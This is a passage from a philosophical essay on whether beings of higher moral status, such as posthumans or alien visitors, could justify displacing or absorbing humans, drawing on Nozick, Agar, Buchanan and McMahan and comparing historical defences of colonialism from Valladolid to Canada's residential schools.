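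Nozick saw this problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considers a position that he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this position we may harm an animal for the benefit of people or other animals, provided that the benefit is greater than the harm, but we may not sacrifice a person for anyone else's benefit. Nozick did not think it was obviously right even about animals. He also asked what would follow if beings from another galaxy ranked above us, and he distinguished three positions that a being could occupy:

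- nobody may sacrifice it for any other being's sake;
- beings above it may sacrifice it for their own sake, but its equals may not;
- its equals may sacrifice it too, if the benefit is large enough.

Most people rank humans highest in moral status and animals lowest. Nozick pointed out that we might be in the middle. Our ordinary moral experience would be the same either way, because we have never encountered beings above us.

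Shulman and Bostrom call a being with higher moral status than a human a "super-patient". Its interests would count for more than ours even if it had no more at stake, which is not true of a super-beneficiary. The idea therefore matters even to people who reject utilitarianism, because they can refuse to maximise total well-being and still give precedence to beings with stronger claims.

Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, describe a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless somebody diverts it onto a track where five sheep are stuck. Most people would divert it. If they are right to, a super-patient might conclude by the same reasoning that it may let many of us die to save one of its own kind, or that it may experiment on us and eat us.

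Even a defender of such rankings might not apply them to every kind of harm. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* quotes McMahan, who thinks that killing a cow is less seriously wrong than killing a person, but finds it less intuitive that a cow's physical suffering matters less than a person's equivalent suffering. If he is right, the visitors' higher status would do more to justify killing us painlessly than making us suffer.

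### A threshold or a scale

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any moral status exists above that of persons. On his broadly Kantian view, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them, and all persons have the same moral status however well they do these things. We don't think a judge who reasons better than a bus driver has a stronger right to life, and Buchanan sees no reason to treat a brilliant posthuman differently. He grants that superior beings might be more admirable than us, but says this would not give them a higher status.

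The equality of human beings does not rule out beings of higher moral status. Agar borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes a being's status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements change nothing but very large ones could. Agar compares a weak threshold to the entry standard for the intermediate class at a language school. Intermediate students vary a good deal and all get the same lessons, yet there is still an advanced class above them. If all human variation is moderate by cosmic standards, humans could likewise be equal to one another without being equal to every other being.

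A strong threshold also creates an odd asymmetry. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports Stan Husi's argument that removing some amount of rationality from a person can make an enormous difference to their status, while adding the same amount is supposed to make none. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a compelling justification and doubts that there is one. Buchanan can point to accountability, which does look more like something a being either has or lacks. A driving licence works this way, since a racing driver is no more licensed than any other licensed driver. But society designed the licence to work like that, and it is less clear that reason confers moral status in the same way.

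Scalar views avoid the asymmetry by letting status rise with psychological capacity. In *How to Count Animals*, Shelly Kagan argues that people count for more than animals because their mental lives are more sophisticated, and he accepts that beings far superior to us might count for more than people. The danger is that a continuous scale would also rank human beings against one another. Kagan tries to avoid this by suggesting that in practice we should recognise only a few levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one. McMahan has proposed a mixed view, on which status rises with psychological capacity until a being reaches the threshold for full status.

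It is also puzzling how any being could have more protection than humans if nobody may sacrifice a human. McMahan answers that human protection is not absolute. He thinks we could rightly sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to keep the reactor from destroying a town. Humans are therefore highly but not completely inviolable, and another being could be more inviolable still. In the language of threshold deontology, it might be permissible to kill a human to save 1,000 innocent people, but a higher being only to save 100,000.

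Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that Buchanan has not successfully answered the worry that enhancement might produce beings with higher moral status than persons and leave ordinary humans with less immunity to being permissibly harmed. He answers instead that even if the unenhanced lost some immunity, the distribution of immunity across all beings need not be worse overall. For example, if sacrificing nine people in ten became harder to justify and sacrificing the tenth became easier, there might be more protection overall.

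Equal status would not protect humans from displacement either. Buchanan himself worries that enhanced people might develop forms of cooperation that ordinary people could not join. Gray reports that Buchanan compares them to bridge players, who don't have to make room for someone who knows only Go Fish. Humans might keep every basic right and still lose any say in how the world works. Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, thinks the exclusion could go further, because the new cooperation might become the standard by which its members decide who can reason at all. We already deny children some of the standing of adults even though they can give reasons. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might see us as gadflies who cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason effectively.

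### Three routes to a higher standing

It is easier to say that super-patients are possible than to say what would make something a super-patient. Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways something could qualify.

We do not give some people more moral consideration because they have more of something we think matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. A moody person who feels every joy and sorrow intensely does not deserve more consideration than a placid one. Schwitzgebel suggests that, to have higher moral status than humans, a superhuman being would need so much more of such a property that it amounted to a difference in kind. Alternatively, it might have the same formal status as a human but interests so rich that in practice they deserved more weight.

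This last possibility resembles what David DeGrazia calls the Interests Model. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that the model gives all sentient beings equal status but allows stronger duties towards those with more or stronger interests. Sparrow thinks interest-based views make it easy to imagine beings with superior claims, since a telepathic being that lived for hundreds of centuries would want things we cannot even consider wanting. Strictly, such a being would be a super-beneficiary rather than a super-patient, though humans whose interests came second might not notice the difference.

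Posthumans might also have higher moral status because of a capacity that we cannot imagine. A sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency or know what it is missing when it fails to follow an ethical norm. Humans may similarly lack a property that matters as much. Someone who thinks that only pleasure confers moral standing can dismiss this possibility. But if several properties confer moral standing, as many philosophers believe, it would be a remarkable coincidence for humans to have them all.

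Finally, we might be unable to count the beings. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some or all of them. We can't tell from "one person, one vote" whether to give it one vote or a hundred. A mind merged from a whole civilisation would raise the same problem, and we might reasonably give its interests more weight than one person's without thinking that any part of it was better than us.

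Gray argues for the reverse ranking. He expects radically enhanced beings to control their mental states, perhaps with implants that calm fear or dampen pain. He thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, so these beings would have a lower status than ours, however valuable their inner lives were. Someone who can switch off pain does need less protection from it. But a few people are born unable to feel pain, and we do not think it is less wrong to kill them. Gray would have to explain why enhanced beings are different.

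### Agar's argument from the levels we know

Agar thinks that beings of higher status are not only possible but likely to exist if enhancement goes far enough. He calls them post-persons, and calls people like us "mere persons". His argument is inductive:

1. Among the things we know, there are at least three levels of moral status, which belong to rocks, to sentient animals such as sheep, and to persons.
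2. Our status as persons rests on practical reasoning, and there is no upper limit on how good a being's practical reasoning can be.
3. It would be surprising if three levels fitted into the small range we know and none into the unlimited range above it.
4. So a sufficiently great improvement would probably bring a being to a fourth level.

Agar compares his argument with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers have found intelligent life on only one planet, but the number of other planets gives them some reason to expect it elsewhere. Agar thinks his argument is stronger because it starts from three known cases.

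Agar also explains why we cannot say what the fourth level would be like. Someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, given a pencil and enough time. Likewise, a creature that fully understood the reasoning that makes someone a person could do that reasoning, and so would be a person. If some kind of reasoning makes someone a post-person, we should expect not to understand it. Buchanan's complaint that nobody has described the higher threshold therefore proves little, though Agar admits that our ignorance is equally consistent with there being no such threshold.

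The three known levels of moral status may be weaker evidence for a fourth than they appear. Things can go well or badly for a sheep but not for a rock, and a person can also make plans and hold others to account. Each step adds a new kind of property that matters morally, rather than improving an existing one. Toads and chimpanzees differ enormously in intelligence, but Agar puts both in the middle level. This pattern suggests that a fourth level would also require a new kind of property, and reasoning might never produce one no matter how much it improved.

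Michael Hauskeller makes the related objection that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. A rock has no moral status because nothing we do can hurt it. On this account, we learn nothing from being told that the visitors have a higher status until we know which capacity they have and why it matters here. We could still suffer and lose our lives, however much better they were at reasoning.

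### Taking a superior being's word for it

Agar replies that if we cannot understand what makes a post-person's status higher, we can defer to someone who does. A moderately good mathematics student may find it absurd that 0.999… equals 1 and still believe it, because better mathematicians say so. Agar thinks we should give similar weight to what sincere, cognitively superior beings tell us about moral status. He draws on Michael Smith's theory that true moral claims are the ones we would accept if we were fully rational and informed. Enhanced beings would fall short of that ideal, but they would be closer to it than we are.

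David Wasserman questions this. He thinks it is extreme, even for someone who believes in objective moral truths, to expect experts to discover them by reasoning, as they do mathematical truths. Smith himself pointed only to people's gradual agreement about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women. All these changes moved towards treating more people as equals. If better moral reasoning has tended to remove ranks, it would be strange to assume that still better reasoning will place a new rank above us. Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would come to believe in their own superiority in good faith.

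The mathematical comparison leaves out our reasons for trusting mathematicians. Students can check many of their teacher's simpler results, and the teacher has little to gain from persuading them that 0.999… equals 1. The visitors would benefit enormously if we accepted their conclusion. Agar requires them to be sincere, but sincere people can still be biased. Aristotle was a better philosopher than nearly all of his contemporaries, and he was presumably sincere when he argued that some people are slaves by nature. The orthogonality thesis is another reason for caution, because a mind could outperform us on every test we can set and know no more than we do about right and wrong.

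It might be reasonable to defer to the visitors if they first corrected us on other moral questions where we could eventually see that they were right, especially if they sometimes ruled against their own interests. Even then, we would have better evidence that they are generally reliable than that this particular claim is true.

Clarke and Savulescu consider a case in which uncertainty about moral status is enough to favour a posthuman over a human. Both are dying, and we can save only one. The posthuman's status may be higher than the human's or the same. Only saving the human could be wrong, so we should save the posthuman. Clarke and Savulescu note that this conclusion may not follow if we are entitled to favour members of our own group. The argument also does not extend to killing. If the two have the same status, we do no wrong by rescuing the posthuman, but we would do a grave wrong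 by killing the human to give the posthuman organs.

### Whether it would be wrong to create them

Agar argues that we should avoid creating post-persons, rather than make way for them, because they would be especially needy. He assumes that they would treat us only as morality allows, but fears that it would allow them to sacrifice us for their benefit. Just as we use monkeys to study human diseases, post-persons might find their human ancestors ideal for studying theirs. Mere persons could not complain about a justified sacrifice, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create post-persons, which made the sacrifice justified. We would not wrong post-persons by choosing not to create them.

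Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, accepts that post-persons are possible but objects that Agar considers only one side. If their arrival makes mere persons worse off, Persson argues, it is bad overall only if the benefits to post-persons do not outweigh that harm. He also thinks that we might gain from living alongside them. Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous* quotes his suggestion that morally wiser post-persons could help us avoid catastrophe. Agar answered the charge of bias by appealing to a conception of justice, inspired by John Rawls, that puts the interests of the worst off first, and in a mixed society they would probably be us.

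In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) argues that Agar is wrong even to assume that post-persons would make us worse off. Monkeys do badly in a world with humans partly because humans mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality permits. If morality required us to compensate animals properly for any harm we did them, they might be no worse off than in a world without us.

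He also imagines a world with all of today's animals but no persons, in which you can create persons. They will often have rich and fulfilling lives, but the other animals will be worse off as a result. It is not obvious that you should refuse to create them. If you need not refuse, a similar choice to create post-persons might be permissible too. In a later article, *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) grants that harm gives critics of enhancement a stronger case than the reasons they most often cite, but he still does not find that case obviously decisive.

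Agar objects to humans creating post-persons and so bringing about their own demotion. The visitors in the opening case already exist, so this objection doesn't apply to them. On Agar's assumptions, we would have no complaint against a post-person once it had arrived. Much therefore depends on whether its arrival really would make it permissible to sacrifice us.

### Whether a higher status lowers ours

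Even if the visitors have a higher moral status than we do, they still need to show that it reduces our protection in order to justify absorbing us. We have the same minds and the same lives to lose as we had before they came.

Agar recognises a gap here and considers two explanations for why nobody may sacrifice a person to provide great benefits for other persons. Persons might have this protection because of their own characteristics, such as the ability to reason about what to do, and would then keep it if a superior being arrived. Or they might have it because no being involved has a higher status, and would then lose it if one appeared. He favours the second, relational explanation because a difference in status seems to permit using the lower being for the higher one's benefit, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments on rhesus monkeys.

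These examples do not support a relational explanation over the alternative. They would do so only if they involved something that its equals may not sacrifice but its superiors may. Gardeners pull up some carrot seedlings so that the rest will have room to grow, and nobody thinks this wrongs the seedlings. Many people would also permit an experiment that killed one monkey to save a hundred other monkeys. If so, the monkey lacks protection because of what it is, or what we take it to be, and not because humans rank above it. In Nozick's terms, carrots and monkeys are in the lowest position, so we cannot learn from them whether anything is in the middle one. Human societies have created middle positions, as when a master could treat a slave in ways that no fellow slave could, but we now think those societies were wrong to do so.

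If inviolability comes in degrees, as McMahan suggests, one being's status could rise without another's falling. If killing a human is justified only to save at least 1,000 lives, and killing a supra-person, as McMahan calls these beings, only to save at least 100,000, the human threshold is still 1,000. Humans would still lose something, because nobody could justify sacrificing a supra-person to save 1,000 of us, and a human would be the likelier choice in an emergency that required one death. But emergencies are rare, and these losses fall far short of a general permission to absorb us.

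Ronald Sandler, in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, argues on similar grounds that creating superior beings does not undermine anyone else's moral status. He thinks a being's status depends on its own capacities and relationships, so its status stays the same if they do. A commenter on his article raises a good objection. Suppose scientists give most chickens the minds of chimpanzees. The remaining chickens keep the same status, but when food runs short, people will feed the enhanced chickens first.

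Sandler accepts that how we should treat a being can depend on who else has claims. He compares this to dividing a fixed stock of goods among more people, which gives everyone a smaller share without lowering anyone's status. He objects, however, to deliberately creating a situation in which some beings must be sacrificed for others. New claimants can reduce a being's fair share, but they do not remove its right not to be killed. Higher status might therefore justify some displacement, if the visitors needed resources and left us enough to live on. Justifying replacement or mental absorption would take a further argument.

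The visitors might insist that our protection depends on how our moral status compares with theirs, and that we have failed to see this. We could not prove them wrong. But Clarke and Savulescu note that superior beings might instead regard human moral status as an absolute value, and conclude that their own higher status is irrelevant to what they may do to us. Nothing in the idea of a super-patient favours the harsher view, and the beings best placed to judge would benefit if that view were accepted.

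### Ruthlessness as a trait

Sparrow thinks these arguments leave out the most important question, whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice us, even if doing so were unjustified. Humans abuse animals far beyond what most theories of moral status would permit, and Sparrow suspects that groups mark themselves as higher partly by mistreating those below them. The character of the stronger party therefore matters as much as its moral status.

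Virtue ethics centers on character and assesses an act partly by asking whether someone with good traits would do it. Ruthlessness is a settled readiness to harm whoever is in the way, without treating the harm as a reason to stop or look for another route. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life is resolute, not ruthless, and so is someone who reluctantly kills one person to save a million after trying everything else. Ruthless people do not search hard for alternatives, and afterwards they do not think they owe anyone anything. Visitors who took the Earth without first looking for a suitable uninhabited planet would be ruthless even if their calculations were correct.

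A ruthless being can also be polite. The hive in *Pluribus* is attentive to Carol even while it works on her frozen eggs. It treats her gently, but her refusal does not change its goal.

Rosalind Hursthouse observed, in an essay on abortion, that people can act within their moral rights and still act cruelly or callously. Even if super-patients had every right to dispossess us, doing so for a slight gain could still be callous, just as it is callous to evict a sick tenant on the day the lease ends. Kant, who thought animals had no rights, condemned cruelty to them because he thought it dulls our feeling for other people. Super-patients would have a similar reason to be careful with us, at least if mistreating us might damage their relationships with one another.

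People we regard as moral exemplars usually put others' interests ahead of their own, and they rarely limit this to those at their own level. If the visitors claimed to be our moral superiors, their willingness to crush a weaker population would be evidence against the claim. It would not be evidence against a claim to be more intelligent or more capable of happiness.

Virtue ethics can judge such beings only to a limited extent. Philosophers such as Philippa Foot explain the virtues by what a kind of creature needs to live well. Humans need compassion and loyalty because we are born helpless and depend on each other throughout our lives. A merged mind with no neighbours or children might flourish without either, and Foot's approach might then give us no grounds for calling its indifference a defect. The approach is more useful to humans who are thinking of becoming posthuman, because they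 would start from a human life and a human idea of a good life. Someone offered a mind that could take a village's land without discomfort could reasonably refuse it, even if it were an improvement in every other way.

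## The claim to civilise "backward" peoples

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, European states conquered weaker peoples on every other inhabited continent, and defenders of these conquests often said they were for the conquered peoples' own good. They claimed that the peoples they called "backward" were less rational, moral or productive than Europeans, and that foreign rule would improve them. Some also predicted that "lower" races would die out whatever anybody did. Colonial governments acted on the claim to civilise, so we can examine its results as well as its logic. We have no comparable record for super-patients, because none has ever tried to justify itself to us.

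### The debate at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas because he had moral doubts about them. He called a panel of theologians and officials to Valladolid to hear from two men. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, both men wanted to spread Christianity but disagreed about whether war and subjugation were a just way to do it.

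Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, thought war against the Indians was just. According to the online encyclopedia EHNE, he spent three hours on the first day of the debate presenting the arguments of his unpublished dialogue, *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*. His opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had first gone to the West Indies in 1502. *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) recounts that Sepúlveda did not hear Las Casas speak. He read a summary of the speech and answered twelve objections he found in it, and Las Casas wrote twelve replies before the panel met again in April 1551.

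One of Sepúlveda's four grounds for conquest, as Columbia College summarises it, was that the "barbarian" is by nature subject to the civilised man. The idea came from Aristotle, who thought that some people lack the reason to govern themselves and are better off with a master. Las Casas did not reject Aristotle outright, but replied that his argument concerns only people who live without law or reason, while the word "barbarian" is also used for anyone who is cruel, has no writing or is not a Christian. He argued that people without law or reason are rare, and that nations with cities, judges and kings are not among them. Sepúlveda had never been to the Americas, and History on Trial's *New Spain* notes that Las Casas also attacked the authority of Sepúlveda's sources.

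Sepúlveda also wanted to punish the Indians, as Spaniards called the peoples of the Americas, for idolatry and other crimes against natural law. He cited God's command to destroy the Canaanites. Las Casas answered that the command covered only seven nations. The laws in Deuteronomy also required the Israelites to offer peace to distant cities and forbade them to abhor Egyptians, even though Las Casas considered Egypt the source of all idolatry. He also denied that Christian rulers had any authority to punish unbelievers who had never been their subjects.

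Sepúlveda also defended conquest as a way to rescue innocent people from human sacrifice. Modern readers may find this his best argument, since many of us accept armed intervention to stop a massacre. Las Casas agreed that the innocent deserve protection, but thought a war would kill many more of them than it saved. He also accused the conquerors of exaggerating the number of victims. Even if he was wrong about the numbers, rescue doesn't require the permanent rule Sepúlveda wanted, since a rescuer can stop the killing and leave.

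Finally, Sepúlveda claimed that conquest would make it easier to preach, while Las Casas thought it would frighten people away from the faith. When Sepúlveda protested that he wanted to subjugate the Indians, not destroy them, Las Casas asked whether anyone could wage a war without killing and, if not, exactly how many people Sepúlveda would have killed, robbed or driven into the mountains. Anyone who proposes to civilise others by force needs to answer this, though the visitors in the opening case might be able to do it without killing, robbing or driving out anyone.

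Las Casas favoured assimilation, as long as it came about through persuasion. He accepted that the Spanish crown had a title to rule the Indies, and he wanted missionaries to establish that rule by preaching "peacefully, sweetly, and lovingly". He would presumably have let the visitors make their offer and objected only to its deadline.

The panel never endorsed Sepúlveda's arguments, and the government banned his treatise. Spanish wars of expansion still continued in the Americas and the Philippines.

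### Weak minds and unused land

The theologian Francisco de Vitoria had already attacked the argument from inferiority in a lecture that *Defending Empire* dates to January 1539. In the translation called *The First Relectio*, he argues that the Indians were of sound mind and truly owned their lands before the Spaniards came. He added that they would have owned their property even if their minds had been weaker. In Teaching American History's text of *De Indis*, he says Aristotle meant only that people with weak minds need others to govern them, as children need their parents, not that we may seize their inheritance and sell them as slaves.

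This left an opening for conquerors who promised to be good guardians. Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), quotes Vitoria's suggestion, made only for the sake of argument, that Spanish princes might govern people who could not run a state, if this was in those people's interest. Vitoria also believed in a natural right to travel and trade, so local princes could not simply keep peaceful Spaniards out, and the Spaniards could defend this right by war. The British lawyer Travers Twiss praised Vitoria for defending the oppressed, but also took a salary to champion Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

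John Locke's argument for settling Indian land does not depend on the Indians being inferior. He held that people come to own natural things by working on them. A deer belongs to the Indian who killed it, but land belongs only to those who cultivate it, which he thought hunters did not do. A constitution for Carolina that Locke helped to draft says that the Indians' "idolatry, ignorance or mistakes" gave settlers no right to expel them. He could therefore reject Sepúlveda's arguments and still justify settlers taking the land. He also claimed that a king in America lived worse than a day labourer in England, which implied that cultivation might benefit even the people who lost their hunting grounds. Emer de Vattel later argued that people who roam over a vast area have no reason to complain when more crowded and industrious nations settle part of it.

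One reply to the charge of waste is that the Indians did farm. Ypi mentions the well-known story that they saved the first English colonists at Jamestown and Plymouth from starvation by bringing them corn and teaching them to plant it. This reply would not help us if the charge were true of us. The visitors could point out that our planet catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that we have no use for the rest. Locke would probably let them collect it. But he also required anyone who takes from the common stock to leave "enough and as good" for others, so the visitors could not dim the light that reaches us.

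Under that requirement, the original inhabitants may also have to give up some of what they hold when needy newcomers arrive. If the visitors desperately needed somewhere to live, we might have to let them have a desert. Locke's argument can therefore justify some displacement, but it does not support assimilation, because it concerns land and not the minds or customs of the people who live on it.

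### Despotism for the sake of improvement

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, gave the claim to civilise its most careful form. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others, but never merely for that person's own good. He made exceptions for children and for "barbarians", whom he thought a despot could rightly rule "provided the end be their improvement" and the despotism actually improved them. In an essay that Ypi quotes, he added that such people could not be relied on to keep rules, and that conquest by foreigners was likely to benefit them.

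Mill's conditions would rule out much of what empires did, since they exclude both despots who enrich themselves and despots who mean well but fail. Mill also thought that the exception ends, and people are entitled to liberty, once they can improve through free and equal discussion. The visitors answer all our questions honestly and we understand at least some of the answers, so by Mill's test they should be arguing with us rather than setting a deadline.

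Posthumans might reply that they can no more talk with us as equals than a parent can with a toddler. Mill gives the weaker party no way to challenge this. In practice the despot decides when the subjects are ready for freedom, and a despot who enjoys ruling has a reason to keep deciding that they are not.

### Factual and principled objections

Critics of conquest can object on factual grounds, by denying that the conquerors were superior or that the conquered gained anything. They can also object on principle, by arguing that conquest would have been wrong even if the conquerors had been superior and had brought real benefits. Las Casas did both. He denied on factual grounds that the Indians were natural slaves, and on principle that Spain had any authority to punish them.

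The factual case against the historical empires is very strong. Anna Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) describes how officials in Leopold's Congo held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber. Up to half of the inhabitants had died by the time his rule ended. Europeans had better ships and guns than the peoples they conquered, but this behaviour does not suggest that they were morally wiser.

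Someone who objects to conquest only on factual grounds has to support it once the facts improve, and many reformers did. Stilz quotes a French critic of forced labour who wrote in 1934 that he accepted "the general and abstract justice of colonization" and wanted to purify it. After the First World War, the League of Nations set up a commission to make sure certain colonies were governed in their inhabitants' interest. Its members, many of them former colonial administrators, investigated abuses and set standards for good imperial government, but did not ask whether there should be imperial government at all.

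### Residential schools

Through its residential schools, Canada's government tried to civilise Indigenous people by force, and some of the promised benefits arrived. For about a century it paid churches to run boarding schools to immerse Indigenous children in a European way of life. Some 150,000 children attended 139 schools. From 1920 the law required Indigenous children between seven and fifteen to go to school, often a boarding school, and parents who resisted could face fines or prison. Many children did not see their families for years. Staff punished them for speaking their own languages, in some cases by sticking needles into their tongues.

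Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission gathered testimony from thousands of former pupils and found widespread neglect and physical and sexual abuse. Its 2015 final report documented about 3,200 deaths. In nearly a third of these cases, neither the government nor the schools had recorded the child's name. The commission called the policy "cultural genocide".

In *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (2013), the economist Donna Feir tried to measure how attending a residential school affected people's later lives. She could not simply compare former pupils with other Indigenous people, because officials tended to pick orphans, children from remote areas and children they considered neglected. Such children might have had harder lives anyway.

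Feir instead used the decline of the residential school system. Residential schools accounted for more than half of Indigenous enrolments in 1945 and less than a fifth in 1965. The Catholic Church resisted closures more in some places than others, depending on what other religious infrastructure was available locally. Feir therefore combined the national decline with the concentration of non-Indigenous Catholics around each community in 1941. This gave her differences in attendance that did not depend on how officials judged a particular child. The method works only if this combination did not affect people's later lives except through school attendance.

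| Outcome in later life | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|
| Graduating, among those who reached high school | 17% more likely |
| Having a job | about 15% more likely |
| Relying on government transfers | 16% less likely |
| Living outside Aboriginal communities | 16% more likely |
| Taking part in traditional activities | 10% less likely |
| Speaking an Aboriginal language at home | 8% less likely |

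Former pupils also earned higher wages. But Feir found suggestive evidence that the schools with the most abuse claims relative to enrolment weakened cultural connection without producing the economic gains.

Gregg's *The Long-Term Effects of American Indian Boarding Schools* (2018) reports a similar pattern in the United States. Reservations that sent a larger share of their pupils to distant boarding schools between 1911 and 1932 now have higher incomes, less poverty and more people who speak only English. Feir's *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* finds that children whose mothers had attended a residential school were healthier than they would otherwise have been but did worse in education.

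These gains are a weaker defence of the policy than they look. Feir compared residential schools with the other schooling available to Indigenous children, which was often terrible. Day schools were short of money and qualified teachers, and a bus to the nearest public school could take two hours each way. The same government was responsible for much of this. Many Indigenous parents wanted education for their children, so Canada could have offered good schools close to home and let families decide. A survey of adults also leaves out children who died at school, and by these measures someone who lived contentedly by hunting and never held a job would count as a failure.

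Still, the case against the schools should not rest on the claim that nobody gained anything from them. Most people who learn that former pupils were more likely to graduate are no less sure that it was wrong to take them from their parents.

### Harm to a group

The Commission used "cultural genocide" to mean the destruction of the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. The Genocide Convention of 1948 does not cover cultural destruction as such, although it does cover forcibly transferring a group's children to another group.

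Article 8 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is much broader. It gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right not to be subjected to "forced assimilation or destruction of their culture". It also requires states to prevent and redress actions whose aim or effect is to deprive them of their integrity as distinct peoples or dispossess them of their lands. The declaration is not legally binding in itself. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it.

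It is not obvious how a group can suffer a harm beyond what its members suffer. One explanation is that some goods exist only when people share them. For example, each child who loses a language leaves its remaining speakers with fewer people to talk to. Another explanation, from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, is that a culture gives people the options from which they choose how to live. On both accounts, individuals are harmed as members of a group. Neither account explains what is bad about the loss once everyone has settled comfortably into another culture. Anyone who still regrets the loss at that point must think that the culture was valuable in itself.

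Feir's study also suggests that immersion in another society may destroy a culture more effectively than force. Indigenous children who lived and studied among mostly non-Indigenous people were, if anything, more assimilated than children in residential schools, who lived with other Indigenous children. Visitors who offered humans places in their schools and careers in their cities might therefore end human ways of life more thoroughly than visitors who punished us for speaking our languages. This would not be forced assimilation if everyone who left had a real option of staying, but those who stayed might still lose a great deal.

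### What is wrong with benign rule

Philosophers looking for a principled objection to colonialism ask what would be wrong with it even if the colonisers governed well. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* calls such a wrong the "per se" wrong, and distinguishes it from what was fundamentally wrong with colonialism as it happened.

Ypi objects that colonialism creates a political association on unequal terms. Two peoples who come into contact should decide together how to live alongside each other, and their institutions should then continue to give both an equal say. Colonisers nearly always deny the colonised that equal say. Benign colonisers might grant it, but they still wrong the colonised if they impose the association without their agreement.

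Ypi compares this to forced marriage. Suppose your parents married you to a tyrannical drunk, then realised their mistake, ended the marriage and forced you to marry someone richer, kinder and more sophisticated. But they have wronged you again in the same way, because you had no say in either marriage.

Her account does not depend on who owned the land, because theories of land ownership have often helped settlers. She even thinks that people have a duty to associate with newcomers on fair terms and may act wrongly if they refuse. But their refusal does not entitle the newcomers to use force, just as someone may not assault you to make you talk to them. A signed treaty is not enough to justify colonial rule if one side has misled the other. When Britain annexed New Zealand, the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi had the Maori chiefs give up all their sovereignty, while the Maori text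 guaranteed the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship".

Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, doubts that this wrong exists. She imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it justly and gives every Canadian an equal vote. If something is still wrong, Sweden must have wronged either the individual Canadians or Canada itself.

If Sweden wronged individual Canadians by ruling them without their consent, then nearly every government wrongs its citizens, since few people ever consented to the state they live in. If it wronged Canada as a collective agent, we need to explain why a collective's will matters. Valentini thinks that collectives matter only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals. Otherwise, a better government would wrong a tyranny by replacing it without its consent, even if the tyranny's subjects welcomed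 the change.

Valentini concludes that a takeover that makes a society more just is not procedurally wrong. Taking over a society that is already reasonably just might be wrong in this way, either because its members value running their own institutions or because ignoring its procedures is disrespectful, as jumping a queue is in Britain. But many colonised societies were probably not reasonably just, and neither were their colonisers. She therefore doubts that this procedural wrong often occurred in actual colonisation. She still holds that colonialism was terrible, and thinks that murder, racism and exploitation are enough to explain why.

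Stilz offers a way to object to takeovers without giving every individual a veto. She distinguishes our interests as "takers", who want institutions to protect and provide for us, from our interests as "makers", who want to see those institutions as something we are doing together. Good foreign rule can satisfy our interests as takers while leaving our interests as makers unmet.

Giving people the vote does not fully satisfy it either. Stilz imagines that France had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya and given all Libyans full French citizenship. Even if the intervention had been justified, the annexation would seem wrong. A referendum across both countries would not have helped, because the French could have outvoted the Libyans ten to one. Britain gave Ireland seats in its parliament, and France eventually gave Algerians the vote, but most people still think Ireland and Algeria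 had a just claim to independence.

Stilz holds that a government must protect basic rights and that most of its people must affirm their part in it. A government that began in conquest can sometimes meet both conditions. Americans overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, but by Stilz's account 93% of voters in Hawaii chose statehood in the 1950s, and she thinks any reason to restore independence had lapsed by then.

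### If the newcomers really were superior

The factual objections would be much weaker against visitors who really were wiser than us and whose rule improved human lives. If they took over without hurting anyone, Las Casas could not accuse them of bloodshed, but he could still deny that they had any authority over people who had never been their subjects.

Vitoria and Mill allow the strong to rule the weak only when the weak cannot manage their own affairs. Even if more advanced beings would govern us better than we do, it does not follow that we cannot govern ourselves. A woman who handles her money sensibly does not need a guardian just because her new neighbour is an accountant. So however superior these beings were, the exception would apply only if they also showed that we fall below some minimum of competence. They might cite our record on nuclear weapons. If they succeeded, Vitoria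 would still hold that our property was ours, and Mill would still require them to prepare us for freedom. Absorbing our minds into theirs could not meet Mill's requirement, because nobody would remain to become free.

Ypi's objection still mostly applies even if the visitors really are superior, because a superior being can impose unequal terms as easily as an inferior one. But it is hard to say what equal terms would be. She rejects treaties that exploit one side's ignorance, and we might be too ignorant to understand anything the visitors asked us to sign. She also leaves open whether good results could sometimes outweigh the wrong of imposing an association, so her argument shows that the visitors would wrong us by taking over, but not that they must never do it.

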